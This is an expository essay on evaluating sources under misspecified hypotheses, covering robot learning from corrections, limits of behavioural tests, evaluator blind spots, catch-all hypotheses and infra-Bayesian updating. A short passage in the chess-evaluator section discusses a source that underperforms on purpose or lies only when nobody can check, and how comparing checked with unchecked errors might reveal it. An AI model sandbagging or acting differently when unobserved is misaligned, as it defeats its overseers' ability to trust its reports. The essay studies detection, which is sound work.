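With enough data, almost any model in practical use will fail some check, but the failure doesn't always matter. For instance, wrongly assuming normally distributed noise may not matter to someone who only needs the curve. It helps to choose statistics that bear on the decision at hand.

### A robot that learns less when it cannot explain a person

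*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) builds a test of fit into the learning process. In its example, a woman pushes a robot arm because she wants it to stay further from her body. The robot's hypotheses about what she wants do not include distance from people, but they do include distance from the table, which her push also changes. A standard learner selects the objective that best explains the push without checking whether any objective explains it well, so it wrongly concludes that she wants the arm closer to the table.

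In the general version of the method, each hypothesis θ is a possible objective, which assigns a cost C_θ(u) to every input u that the person might give. The robot assumes that people tend to choose inputs with low costs:

P(u | θ, β) = exp(−β C_θ(u)) / Σ exp(−β C_θ(u′)),

where the sum runs over all possible inputs u′ and becomes an integral if there is a continuous range of them. If β is zero, the person acts at random. As β grows, the model expects the person to choose the best input more and more reliably. Designers usually fix β in advance. Bobu and colleagues have the robot estimate it along with θ, and treat it as a measure of the robot's confidence that it understands the input.

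Suppose an objective assigns costs of 0, 1 and 2 to three possible pushes. With β = 2, their probabilities are about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. With β = 0, each has probability 1/3. The lowest-cost push is therefore more probable under β = 2, while the highest-cost push is about 21 times more probable under β = 0. In general, if an input's cost is at least the average over all possible inputs, the best estimate of β is zero. When β is zero, every objective gives the input the same probability, so the posterior over objectives equals the prior.

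If the most likely β is low under every objective, the robot can conclude that it has not understood. In a collaborative task, it might stop and ask for clarification. In a task that the person only occasionally corrects, it might ignore the correction and continue.

Estimating β and θ together is too slow while the arm is moving, so for physical corrections the researchers use a shortcut. The robot looks for the smallest push, u*, that would have changed the features it knows about in the same way as the actual push, u. It then estimates

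β̂ = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)),

where ‖u‖ is the size of the push, k is the number of dimensions in which the person can push, and λ is the weight given to effort. If someone pushes straight down, there is no much easier way to bring the arm closer to the table, so β̂ is high. If someone pushes mostly sideways, a much smaller push would have had the same effect on that distance, so β̂ is low and the person probably wanted something else.

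The robot then revises its objective by

new θ = old θ − α × w × (change in the features),

where α sets the speed of learning and w is the robot's probability that its features can explain the push. Standard learning has w = 1 for every push. To find out which values of β̂ to expect, the researchers recorded pushes from 12 people, told each person what to correct, and varied which features the robot knew about. On average, β̂ was higher when the robot knew the relevant feature (p = 0.0017).

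The researchers then ran a user study with 12 new participants, ten of whom had technical backgrounds. The robot arm carried a cup to a table either too high or at the wrong angle. Each fault was tested in two tasks, one where the robot's model included the relevant feature and one where it did not. Participants saw the faulty movement and the desired one, practised once, and corrected the arm in two recorded rounds. They did this with both the standard method and the new one, in random order and without knowing how either worked.

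The main measure was regret, the difference in features between the desired movement and the actual one. When the robot lacked the relevant feature, the new method had significantly lower regret (p = 0.001). When the robot had the feature, there was no significant difference (p = 0.9991). In a survey, participants reported less unintended learning with the new method (p = 0.0046), but no significant difference in whether the robot completed the task or understood what they wanted. That makes sense, because ignoring a correction keeps the robot from learning something false but doesn't teach it what the person wanted. The study was small and covered only simple movements with a few features, so it gives weak evidence that the method doesn't worsen performance when the hypothesis class is adequate.

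The method makes errors in both directions. In a study by Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, 12 people guided the robot's arm through whole movements by hand. The robot could represent efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. When people tried to avoid the laptop, the robot inferred the right objective with high confidence from ten of the 12 demonstrations. When they tried to keep the cup away from their own bodies, which the robot could not represent, its confidence was correctly low under every objective.

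But from a different starting position, some people who were keeping the robot away from their bodies also happened to keep it away from the laptop, so the robot became confident that they cared about the laptop. The researchers warn that such errors will be more common in richer hypothesis classes, because some wrong hypothesis will usually explain a single input quite well. They recommend collecting more data, and more varied data, so that no single wrong hypothesis can explain all of it.

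The opposite error occurred when people tried to keep the cup close to the table, an objective that was in the robot's hypothesis class. Under the robot's cost function, the best movement lowers the cup to the table at once and keeps it there. Most people lowered it gradually, so a single demonstration looked noisy and was not enough for the robot to clearly identify the objective. With all 12 demonstrations, the robot identified it correctly.

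### What lack of fit is evidence for

In the table example, the robot had the right objective but a poor model of how people demonstrate it. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't tell this problem from a missing objective, and evaluators often face a similar ambiguity.

Suppose the evaluator is a club chess player judging an unfamiliar source of moves, with hypotheses about how beginners, club players and masters play. The source gives up its queen for no visible return, which is very improbable under every hypothesis. The source may have moved at random or miscalculated, or the software may have garbled its move. It may be playing badly on purpose to mislead the evaluator about its strength, or it may have seen a win that the evaluator cannot see.

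A baffling move is fairly likely under all five explanations. If it is equally likely under each, it doesn't change their relative odds. The evaluator therefore shouldn't treat its surprise as evidence of superior skill, especially since random moves are at least as hard to predict as a grandmaster's.

To tell the explanations apart, the evaluator needs cases where they predict different observations. If the evaluator presents the same position several times, a source that moves at random will probably vary its reply, while one with a settled plan or a systematic error will tend to repeat it. To test the channel, the evaluator can send a known message through it or get the move by a second route.

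The evaluator can often tell skill from error by the results, without following the reasoning. A club chess player can see who has been checkmated. If the source wins 18 of 20 games against players as strong as the evaluator, the evaluator would have about a 1 in 5,000 chance of doing at least as well. That is good evidence of skill, although any particular move may still be a mistake.

Deception is harder to identify. Honest errors should not depend on whether the source benefits from them or on whether anyone is likely to check. The evaluator can therefore compare the errors in outputs that serve the source's interests with those in outputs that don't, and the errors in checked outputs with those in outputs the source had no reason to think anyone would check. A difference would be evidence of deception, though it could also mean that the unchecked questions were harder. If the source lies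 only when nobody can ever check, the record will not show a difference.

### When the data cannot show lack of fit

A check can only find problems that affect the data it uses. The grader who sees twenty correct answers to easy questions is nearly certain that the solver is right 90% of the time. Under that hypothesis, twenty correct answers have a probability of about 0.12, so a check with the usual 5% threshold does not reject it.

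After 29 correct answers the probability falls below 5%, which finally triggers the alarm. But the solver now looks even better than the grader thought. The obvious repair is to add the hypothesis that the solver is always right, which fits the easy answers perfectly but is even further from the truth about the hard ones.

*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) calls two hypotheses behaviourally equivalent under a test if they assign the same probabilities to everything the test can record. The test results alone cannot distinguish such hypotheses, although they may make completely different predictions about cases outside the test. A finite test can therefore, at best, narrow the possibilities to a set of equivalent hypotheses. The grader could overcome this limit by checking some hard questions, if it had a way to do so.

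Jiang (2019), in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, proves that a finite sample may not reveal whether a case is realizable, even when it is drawn from exactly the right questions. In the proof, an evaluator has a single hypothesis, that the answer to every question is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The answers could come from either of two sources. One flips a fair coin each time it answers, so the hypothesis is exactly right. The other reads each answer from a fixed list, filled in beforehand by coin flips. The true probability of each answer is then 0 or 1, and the hypothesis is as wrong as a constant forecast of one half can be.

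As long as no question comes up twice, the two sources produce answers with the same distribution. Suppose there are a billion possible questions and the evaluator sees the answers to 1,000 of them, drawn at random. The chance of any repeat is about 0.05%. If the two sources are equally likely at the start, no method can identify the right one more than about 50.03% of the time. A larger sample helps, but for any sample size, a large enough number of possible questions brings the success rate as close to 50% as one likes.

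The evaluator can solve this problem if it can choose the questions. Suppose it asks ten questions twice each. The source with the list gives the same answer both times, whereas the coin flipper repeats all ten of its answers with probability 1/1,024. An evaluator that only has a record of past outputs can't run this test.

Repetition can also mislead. A source that remembers its earlier answers may repeat them to stay consistent, even if it first chose them at random. Resetting the source removes the memory but can make even pure noise repeat exactly. Jiang points out that copying the complete memory of a simulated environment also copies the state of its random-number generator, so everything afterwards is deterministic.

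In Jiang's example, if the questions keep changing, one half is the best possible forecast for either source, so an evaluator that only needs to forecast new answers loses nothing by not knowing which source it faces. Jiang also proposes, more broadly, basing guarantees on assumptions about averages over the data, which a finite sample can test, instead of on the exact probabilities for each case.

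### Distinctions the evaluator does not draw

Every check described so far assumes that the evaluator can perceive what is wrong. Mahran studies what happens when it can't. The theory describes each agent, whether evaluator or source, by a partition, which sorts all possible inputs into groups whose members the agent cannot tell apart. It assumes that an agent's output depends only on the input's group. The evaluator also computes its test statistics from what it perceives, so a predictive check cannot respond to a difference between inputs in the same evaluator group.

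A simplified version of Mahran's worked example has four inputs. Each is a written solution whose reasoning is valid or flawed and whose final answer is 3 or 8. The evaluator reads only the final answer. The three sources below differ in what they detect.

| | What it notices | Inputs it cannot tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator | Final answer | Valid 3 and flawed 3; valid 8 and flawed 8 |
| Ann | Reasoning and final answer | None |
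| Ben | Final answer | Valid 3 and flawed 3; valid 8 and flawed 8 |
| Cai | Reasoning, but misreads 8 as 3 | Valid 3 and valid 8; flawed 3 and flawed 8 |

The evaluator gives each source what Mahran calls an echo test. It sends a solution and accepts any reply it cannot distinguish from what it sent. Suppose Ann and Ben always reply with a valid solution with the same final answer. Both pass on all four inputs, and their replies are identical. The evaluator learns that both can tell 3 from 8, but not that Ann also notices the reasoning.

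Cai has to give the same reply to the valid 3 and the valid 8 because he can't tell them apart. The evaluator can, so it rejects at least one of these replies. Cai's failure shows a weakness in only one area. It doesn't show that he perceives less than the evaluator overall, since he notices flaws in reasoning that the evaluator can't detect.

Mahran proves both results in general. A source that separates every pair of inputs the evaluator separates can pass any test the evaluator can grade, as long as each input has an acceptable reply. A source that merges two inputs with no acceptable reply in common must fail on at least one of them. No other test the evaluator can grade reveals more than the echo test about which inputs a source separates.

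Passing therefore proves that a source draws certain distinctions, because it cannot act on a distinction it doesn't perceive. Failing does not prove that it lacks them, because it can ignore a distinction it does perceive. Ann could reply "valid 3" to everything and fail on both 8s, just as someone who couldn't tell 3 from 8 would. An evaluator can conclude from a failure that the source lacks a distinction only by assuming that the source passes whenever it can. Without that assumption, the evaluator can put only a lower limit on what the source perceives.

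Adding a second evaluator can raise this limit, but asking the source harder questions can't, because that doesn't change what the first evaluator can perceive. Suppose the second evaluator reads only the reasoning and knows nothing about final answers. Together, the two evaluators can tell all four inputs apart. Ann can pass their joint test by returning each solution unchanged, which proves that she notices the reasoning. Ben must now fail on at least two of the four inputs.

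The second evaluator helps, even though it is not better than the first overall, because it separates a pair of inputs that the first merges. An evaluator that checks whether the final answer is odd or even would add nothing, because it too only separates 3 from 8. The number of evaluators matters much less than whether they detect different things, and judges that tend to make the same errors add little to one another.

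The first evaluator may not know that it needs help. A valid 3 followed later by a flawed 3 looks to it like the same solution seen twice, so it can't discover this blind spot by looking at solutions one at a time. Seeing both side by side might reveal the difference, because the pair counts as a new input in the theory.

The theory's guarantees rest on strong assumptions. To be sure of catching every weakness, the evaluator must test every input, which is feasible with four inputs but not with all those a real AI system can receive. The theory also assumes that agents have no memory between questions and that they tell two inputs apart either completely or not at all, whereas real perception comes in degrees. The proof that a more perceptive source can pass shows only that suitable replies exist. To find one, the source must know how the evaluator groups inputs and be able to work out a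 reply that fits.

Random replies weaken the guarantees but do not remove them. If Cai guesses between 3 and 8 each time, he passes on both valid solutions with probability one quarter, and no source that merges them can do better. If the evaluator presents each solution five times, Cai's chance of passing every time is at most 1 in 1,024.

A source can also draw a distinction without using it well. A program that returns its input unchanged passes every echo test, even if it can't solve any of the problems. Competence still requires the relevant distinctions, because if two questions have no correct answer in common, a source that can't tell them apart will get at least one wrong.

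## Reserving probability for hypotheses not yet thought of

If every hypothesis fits badly, the truth is probably something the evaluator has not thought of. An evaluator can allow for this from the start by reserving some probability for the catch-all hypothesis, the statement that none of the hypotheses stated so far is true. For example, the grader who considers only success rates of 0.6 and 0.9 could divide 95% of the prior between them and give the catch-all the other 5%.

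The philosopher and physicist Abner Shimony made the catch-all part of a theory of scientific inference in 1970. He thought scientists should reason about a limited list of seriously proposed hypotheses and extend it as new proposals came in. The catch-all stood for every hypothesis not yet on the list, and Shimony advised against giving it a numerical probability. Leonard Savage had suggested the same device in a discussion published in 1962, where his fellow statisticians George Barnard and Dennis Lindley argued about whether it could work.

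### The probability of the data under "something else"

Mayo's post *G.A. Barnard* reproduces an exchange between Barnard and Savage. Barnard pointed out that the probabilities of a list of hypotheses add up to 1 only if the list is complete, and nobody can list every hypothesis that might explain the data. Savage replied that one can always complete the list by adding "something else", which will usually be very improbable. Barnard then asked for the probability that a penny lands heads given "something else", which nobody knows but which is needed to apply Bayes' rule.

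The grader's case shows how much depends on it. The twenty correct answers have an average probability of about 0.061 under the two stated hypotheses. Under the catch-all, they could have any probability x between 0 and 1. If the catch-all's prior is 5%, its posterior is

0.05x / (0.05x + 0.95 × 0.061),

which is zero if x = 0 and about 46% if x = 1.

Lindley thought Barnard's question was a distraction. To him, a posterior only gives the relative probabilities of the hypotheses suggested so far, and if somebody thinks of a good new one tomorrow, "of course we bring it in". He gave all the unstated hypotheses together a prior of ε and did not care what it was, as long as it was not 1. Barnard answered that ε, a letter normally used for small quantities, could be anything up to 1, and that "choice of letter has an emotional significance".

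Some questions do not depend on ε. Savage's example was the melting point of californium, which might turn from solid to gas without melting. A chemist can still calculate the probability of each melting point on the assumption that there is one. Similarly, the grader's odds of 3,325 to 1 for 0.9 over 0.6 are correct whatever x is. But Barnard's objection matters when the evaluator has to act. To decide whether to rely on a source, it needs the probability that the source is reliable, which may be very different from the probability that the source is reliable if one of two descriptions is true.

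### Splitting the catch-all

Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, turn the catch-all into a method they call open-minded Bayesianism. They treat each hypothesis as a set of probability distributions over the possible data. A precise hypothesis, such as "right with probability 0.9", contains a single distribution. The catch-all contains every distribution that the stated hypotheses leave out. They do not divide the catch-all's prior among these distributions, so the data have no single probability under the catch-all.

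Most of the time, the evaluator ignores the catch-all and treats every posterior as conditional on one of the stated hypotheses being true, as Lindley did. When somebody proposes a new hypothesis, the evaluator does the following:

1. Take part of the catch-all's prior and give it to the new hypothesis.
2. Calculate the probability that the new hypothesis gives to all the data so far.
3. Recalculate the posteriors as if the new hypothesis had been on the list from the beginning.

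Adding a new hypothesis doesn't change the ratios between the probabilities of the old ones, because the new hypothesis takes its prior entirely from the catch-all and doesn't affect how well the old ones predicted the data. Bayes' rule similarly preserves the ratios between all the possibilities that the evidence leaves open.

In Wenmackers and Romeijn's example, a food inspector tests five dishes from a restaurant and finds salmonella in all of them. She had assumed that each dish has a 1% chance of infection in a careful kitchen and a 20% chance in a careless one. Even in a careless kitchen, the probability that all five dishes are infected is only 0.00032. She then realises that her test strips may be contaminated, which would make every test positive. If she gives all three hypotheses equal priors, contaminated strips are 3,125 times as probable as a careless kitchen after the five positive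 tests. A standard Bayesian cannot reach this conclusion, because the contamination hypothesis had no prior when the results came in.

Now suppose that, after the twenty correct answers, somebody suggests to the grader that the solver is right on easy questions and at chance on hard ones. The grader takes enough from the catch-all to give the three stated hypotheses equal priors. Conditional on one of them being true, the results are:

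| Hypothesis | Prior | Probability of the 20 easy answers | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right with probability 0.9 | 1/3 | 0.12 | 0.108 |
| Right with probability 0.6 | 1/3 | 0.00004 | 0.00003 |
| Right on easy questions, at chance on hard ones | 1/3 | 1 | 0.892 |

The odds for 0.9 over 0.6 are still 3,325 to 1, but the forecast for a hard question falls from 0.90 to 0.54, close to the true value of 0.5. This improvement depends on a lucky suggestion. If someone had instead proposed that the solver is always right, that hypothesis would also have had a posterior of 0.892, and the forecast for a hard question would have risen to 0.99.

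### An endless supply of hypotheses that fit the past

The forecasts of a standard Bayesian, like those of Solomonoff's mixture, are guaranteed to converge to the true probabilities if its hypothesis class contains the true hypothesis. In *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism*, Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021) show that an open-minded Bayesian has the same guarantee once somebody has stated the true hypothesis, as long as only finitely many new hypotheses arrive after that. If new hypotheses keep arriving forever, the forecasts may never converge.

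The proof uses hypotheses tailored to the past. In a numerical example, a coin is fair, and the evaluator gives a prior of 1/2 to that hypothesis and 1/2 to the catch-all. New hypotheses keep arriving. Each assigns probability 1 to the exact sequence of flips so far, 0.9 to heads on the next flip, and 1/2 to heads on each flip after that. The evaluator gives the first new hypothesis a prior of 1/4, the second 1/8, and so on, so the catch-all always has some probability left.

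Suppose the tenth new hypothesis, with a prior of 1/2,048, arrives 20 flips after the ninth. Each earlier hypothesis, including the true one, gave those 20 flips a probability of at most about 1 in 580,000, while the tenth gives them a probability of 1. Its posterior is therefore above 99%, and the evaluator forecasts heads with a probability of about 0.9. The same happens with every later arrival if each gap is about one flip longer than the last, which offsets the halving of the priors. New hypotheses here get far too much probability, the opposite of the philosopher John Earman's worry that new theories would get too little from a shrinking catch-all.

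The usual guarantee fails even though the true hypothesis keeps its prior of one half throughout. That guarantee applies to forecasts that all come from one prior over one list of hypotheses, but the open-minded evaluator changes its list after making forecasts and gives each new hypothesis credit for past forecasts it never contributed to.

Sterkenburg and de Heide's repair removes this reward. The evaluator treats each new hypothesis as if it had given the past data the same probability as the evaluator's own forecasts did. Its posterior therefore starts equal to its prior (both conditional on the list being complete), and only later data can raise it. In the coin example, the tenth hypothesis now starts at about 1/2,000 and barely affects the forecast. Sterkenburg and de Heide prove that if the evaluator follows this rule with a fixed total reserve, and somebody eventually states the true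 hypothesis, the forecasts for the next output converge to the true probabilities with probability 1.

The repair also restores the bound on log loss. After a hypothesis arrives with a prior of w, the evaluator's further loss exceeds the hypothesis's own loss over the same period by at most ln(1/w). For a true hypothesis that arrives tenth with a prior of 1/2,048, the excess is at most about 7.6.

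### What the repair gives up

The food inspector can no longer conclude from her five results that the strips are contaminated. If she gives that hypothesis a prior of one third, its probability stays there until she does more tests. Likewise, if the grader gives "right on easy questions, at chance on hard ones" a prior of one third, its probability stays at one third, and the forecast for a hard question falls only to 0.77. The solver would have to get another 27 easy questions right before this hypothesis reached 0.89, the probability it previously had immediately.

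Not counting old evidence for a new hypothesis is a serious drawback when new data are expensive, and an evaluator with only a fixed record can never learn anything from a hypothesis introduced later. It also conflicts with scientific practice, since old evidence has supported new theories in important historical cases, as the philosopher Clark Glymour pointed out in 1980.

Sterkenburg and de Heide defend the rule as a way to evaluate a hypothesis only after somebody has stated it. That makes sense if the proposer has seen the data and may have fitted the hypothesis to them, but much less sense if the proposer has not seen them. A false hypothesis chosen without seeing the data has at most a 1/k chance of giving them at least k times the probability that the true hypothesis gives them. So an evaluator could hide part of the record from whoever proposes hypotheses and credit the hypotheses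 for predicting that part. This would matter most when the source itself suggests explanations of its own behaviour to the evaluator.

The guarantee covers forecasts of the next output, and Sterkenburg and de Heide leave open whether it extends to forecasts further ahead. Contrary to Shimony's advice, the catch-all needs a definite prior, because without one nothing limits how much probability new hypotheses can take from it. The method also includes no rule for when the evaluator should look for a new hypothesis or where to find one.

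### Reverse Bayesianism

Economists have studied the same problem under the name of unawareness, which means that a decision-maker does not consider a possibility at all. *Reverse Bayesianism*, by Karni and Vierø, defines a state of the world by which consequence each available act would have. With two acts and two consequences, there are four states. Discovering a third consequence adds five states, for a total of nine. Discovering a third act instead splits each of the four states in two.

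Karni and Vierø's rule, reverse Bayesianism, keeps the ratios between the probabilities of the old events the same after such a discovery. They derive it from conditions on how people choose, one of which is that the discovery doesn't change a person's preferences when the person considers only the old states. The rule doesn't fully determine the new probabilities, but Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum show that adding an assumption, act independence, does if the decision-maker also knows the probabilities of the events that a new act creates. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2021) extend the theory to discoveries that rule out some of the old states.

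Steele and Stefánsson argue in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* that rationality does not require the ratios to stay the same. In one of their examples, you see your partner enter your best friend's house on an evening when your partner claimed to be working late. You conclude that they are having an affair and are not just warm friends. Then someone suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for you. This possibility had not occurred to you, and it makes an affair less probable relative to warm friendship.

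Anna Mahtani gives an even simpler example, which Steele and Stefánsson discuss in *Beyond Uncertainty*. Suppose you are about to see a fair coin tossed and believe that the tails side always shows a lion, so you give heads and the lion a probability of one half each. You then realise that some of these coins show Stonehenge instead of the lion. The probability of heads should stay at one half and the probability of the lion should fall below it, so the ratio between them changes.

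A defender of the rule could split the change into two steps, in which you first become aware of the new possibility without changing any ratios and then update on what it implies. Steele and Stefánsson reply that nothing happens between the two steps that could justify the second. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, divides the process differently. He argues that, to handle Mahtani's cases, we need a theory of how awareness changes before we can state a rule for extending beliefs to the new possibilities.

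These objections are weaker against open-minded Bayesianism than against a general rule about beliefs. Steele and Stefánsson accept that the ratio rule may be defensible in the limited settings its advocates designed it for, such as mutually exclusive scientific theories. The grader's hypotheses are of this kind. "Right with probability 0.9" assigns each possible record the same probability after the new suggestion as before, so the grader has no reason to change the odds between it and the 0.6 hypothesis. But the odds that the solver will get the next hard question right fall from about 9:1 to about 1.2:1. An evaluator should therefore preserve the ratios between fully specified hypotheses and recalculate everything else. If a hypothesis is vague, such as "the solver is competent", a new possibility can change what it predicts, and its odds against its rivals may then need to change too.

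Steele and Stefánsson also doubt that the catch-all makes sense. They argue that understanding "everything else" requires some grasp of all the possibilities, including those a person cannot describe. De Canson's *The Nature of Awareness Growth* defends catch-alls and argues that orthodox Bayesianism handles growing awareness well. Steele and Stefánsson's objection has little force when the evaluator knows every output the source could produce, because the set of all probability distributions over those outputs is then well defined. It is stronger when the evaluator may have overlooked a kind of output, a case that Wenmackers and Romeijn leave for further work.

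### Can evidence raise the catch-all before there is a new hypothesis?

The inspector became suspicious before she thought of the test strips, because five infected dishes were so improbable under both her hypotheses. It seems her probability for "something else" should have risen at that point. But Bayes' rule raises the probability of this catch-all only if the data are more probable under it than they are on average under the stated hypotheses, and the data have no definite probability under the catch-all.

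An evaluator could give the catch-all a likelihood by assuming that every sequence of outputs is equally likely under it. This works for the evaluator who believes that a fair coin lands heads with probability 1/4 or 3/4. After 55 heads in 100 flips, a catch-all with a prior of 1% rises to more than 99%. But it fails for the grader whose list contains only 0.6 and 0.9. After twenty correct easy answers, the catch-all falls from 1% to about one in six million, even though it is true. The assumption only adds one more hypothesis, that the outputs are random, and this hypothesis does well only when the source looks random.

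A better approach is to update on a single event whose probability the evaluator can estimate, such as the failure of a predictive check. Suppose a check fails 5% of the time when one of the stated hypotheses is true. The evaluator's past experience suggests that it fails about half the time when none of them is. If the catch-all starts at 10%, a failed check raises it to

(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.05) ≈ 53%.

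The evaluator doesn't need to know what the missing hypothesis is, only how often such checks have failed in similar cases.

Steele and Stefánsson accept this kind of reasoning, provided the catch-all stands only for possibilities the person suspects are missing. People can learn from experience that they tend to overlook things in new or complicated situations. For example, a policy-maker considering a plan to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight may expect unforeseen harm because major new technologies have caused it before. Steele and Stefánsson also defend a principle they call Awareness Reflection, which says that if an evaluator expects to become more aware and no less rational or informed, its present probability for a claim should equal the average of the probabilities it expects to have then. So an evaluator that expects to give "something else" more probability once it can spell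 out the details should raise that probability now.

Evidence can therefore rationally raise the catch-all's probability first, but only if the evaluator has relevant experience and the missing hypothesis affects the evidence. The grader's twenty easy answers pass the check. With the same numbers, this result lowers the catch-all's probability from 10% to about 5.5%, when it should have risen. The grader would need some other reason for suspicion, such as knowing that most solvers do worse on hard questions.

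Raising the catch-all's probability still doesn't give the evaluator a forecast. Suppose the catch-all has a probability of 53% and the stated hypotheses together give the next answer a 0.9 probability of being right. Since the catch-all could give it any probability from 0 to 1, the overall probability is between 0.42 and 0.95. This range is as wide as the catch-all's probability, which helps explain why Savage thought "something else" was workable only for people who could honestly tell themselves it was rather improbable.

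## Sets of probabilities and worst-case decisions

An evaluator that keeps a catch-all may end up with a range of forecasts, and it still has to decide whether to rely on the source. Suppose the grader can either act on a hard answer or refrain. Acting gains 1 if the answer is right and loses 3 if it is wrong, and refraining is worth 0. If the answer is right with probability p, the expected value of acting is

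p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3,

which is positive only if p is above 0.75.

After the solver answers twenty easy questions correctly, the grader with only 0.6 and 0.9 on its list puts p at almost exactly 0.9. It expects to gain 0.6 per question, so it acts. But the solver gets only half the hard questions right, so the grader loses an average of 1 per question on those.

Now suppose the grader accepts that easy answers are poor evidence about hard ones, and commits only to p being between 0.5 and 0.9. The expected value of acting then ranges from −1 to 0.6. Under the maximin rule, the grader chooses the option with the highest worst-case expected value. The worst case is −1 for acting and 0 for refraining, so the grader refrains.

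### Credal sets

The range from 0.5 to 0.9 is a credal set, a set of probability distributions that together represent one state of belief. Theorists usually require the set to be closed, so that it includes its own boundary, and convex, so that it includes every mixture of its members. Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, points out that these requirements don't change decisions made under the maximin rule. An act's expected value under a mixture is an average of its expected values under the members, so it can't be lower than the lowest of them. A grader who considers only p = 0.5 and p = 0.9 therefore makes the same decisions as one who considers the whole range.

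A credal set differs from a prior over the same possibilities because it doesn't weight them. An even prior over "right on half the hard questions" and "always right" gives a forecast of 0.75, at which the expected value of acting is exactly 0, so the slightest change in the prior decides whether the grader acts. With a credal set from 0.5 to 1, the grader judges acting by the worst case, 0.5, and refrains.

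Many people choose as if they had credal sets. In Daniel Ellsberg's urn problem, one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mix. People usually value a $100 bet on red from the second urn as highly as a bet on black from it, but value both less than the same bets on the first urn. If money is all that counts, a single probability of red for each urn can't explain this, because it would make the values of the two bets on that urn add up to $100. Kosoy shows that a credal set can explain these choices. If the probability of red in the second urn is between 0.4 and 0.6, each bet on it is worth $40 in the worst case, while each bet on the first urn is worth $50.

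### Hypotheses about part of a source

A credal set can fix some features of a source and leave the rest open, whereas a precise hypothesis must assign a probability to every output. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel built a theory of learning called infra-Bayesianism on this idea. The podcast AXRP (2021) described it as a way to handle environments that an agent's hypotheses don't cover, or that simulate the agent and respond to what it would do.

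*Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, the founding essay by Diffractor (Appel's pen name) and Vanessa, uses the example "every other bit is a 0". The credal set for this hypothesis contains every distribution over sequences that obeys the rule, however complicated the remaining bits are. A learner can therefore discover the rule and use it without being able to describe the whole sequence.

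Kosoy gives a more practical example of an engineer who sets a city's traffic lights each day. Residents of one neighbourhood drive either to the beach or to the cinema. The average total number of these trips is constant, but the split depends on the weather, the films and perhaps the lights themselves. Each hypothesis specifies two averages, the total number of leisure trips and the number of trips on a third road that crosses both routes. Its credal set contains every distribution with those averages. The engineer can learn both averages from experience, and chooses the settings that keep waiting times low even under the worst split.

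For the grader, a partial hypothesis might be "the solver has at least an 80% chance of being right on each hard question". This leaves open which questions are harder, whether the solver's errors follow a pattern, and whether the solver changes over time.

### Why updating each member separately goes wrong

The obvious way to learn with a credal set is to apply Bayes' rule to every member, but an agent that does this may abandon its own best plan. Diffractor and Vanessa show this with a fair coin. The agent sees how the coin lands, says "heads" or "tails", and receives a reward that depends on which of two environments it is in:

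- In COPY, it gets 1 for saying what the coin shows and 0 otherwise.
- In REVERSE HEADS, it gets 0.5 on tails whatever it says. On heads, it gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

The agent has no probability for either environment. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight. On tails, saying "tails" helps in COPY and costs nothing in REVERSE HEADS, so two plans remain worth considering:

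| Plan | Value in COPY | Value in REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always say "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Say what the coin shows | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Always saying "tails" is better. (Diffractor and Vanessa do not let the agent randomise, because that would assume a source of random numbers that the environment can't read or influence.)

Suppose the coin lands heads. Both environments gave this a probability of one half, so Bayes' rule changes neither. Saying "heads" is now worth 1 in COPY and 0 in REVERSE HEADS, while saying "tails" is worth 0 in COPY and 1 in REVERSE HEADS. Both acts have a worst case of 0, so the agent no longer has a reason to follow its plan. If somebody offered it an extra 0.1 for saying "heads", it would accept, although this would lower the worst case of the whole plan from 0.5 to 0.3.

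The agent's calculation leaves out what it would have received if the coin had landed tails. Saying "tails" in that case contributed 0.5 to the plan's value in COPY (a reward of 1 with probability one half) but only 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. Including these amounts, saying "heads" is worth 1 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS, while saying "tails" is worth 0.5 in COPY and 0.75 in REVERSE HEADS. The worst cases are again 0.25 for "heads" and 0.5 for "tails", so the agent keeps to its plan.

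### The infra-Bayesian update

Infra-Bayesianism stores this extra information in each member of the set. A member has a probability distribution μ over possible histories, a weight λ and an offset b. If f(h) is the reward for a complete history h, the member's value is

λ × E_μ[f] + b,

where E_μ[f] is the average of f under μ. An infradistribution is a set of these members, and its value is the lowest that any member gives. After an observation, the agent updates each member as follows:

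1. Remove the histories that the observation rules out, and reduce the weight to match the probability of those that remain.
2. Calculate what the agent's plan would have earned in the removed histories, multiplied by their probability, and add it to the offset.
3. Rescale the whole set so that a certain reward of 0 has value 0 and a certain reward of 1 has value 1.

A member that gave the observation a low probability now has a low weight, so the agent's next act has little effect on that member's value. If the set has only one member, the procedure reduces to Bayes' rule.

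The offset also helps with dilation, where new information makes every forecast vaguer. Wheeler (2021), in *Moving Beyond Sets of Probabilities*, says that the theory of lower previsions, which works with worst-case expectations, avoids all the updating anomalies Gong and Meng highlighted except dilation.

Suppose a solver has answered a hard question, and a fair coin has landed out of the grader's sight. The grader's set of probabilities includes every value a from 0 to 1 for the probability that the answer is right, and the coin is independent of the answer. Someone who knows both results reports "match" if the coin shows heads and the answer is right, or tails and the answer is wrong. Otherwise they report "no match". Before the report, every member of the set gives heads a probability of one half. The member with value a changes this to a after "match" and to 1 − a after "no match", so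 after either report the set's probabilities for heads range from 0 to 1.

Before the report, a bet that wins 2 on heads and loses 1 on tails has an expected value of 0.5. If the grader updates each member separately, the bet's worst-case expected value is −1 after either report, so the grader would decline the bet after hearing the report and would even pay to avoid hearing it.

An infra-Bayesian grader that plans to accept the bet after either report will still accept it once the report arrives, even though the probability of heads is still vague. After "match", accepting contributes ½(3a − 1) to the plan's value, and the offset for "no match" is ½(2 − 3a). These add up to 0.5 for every a. If the grader declined after "match", only the offset would remain, with a worst case of −0.5.

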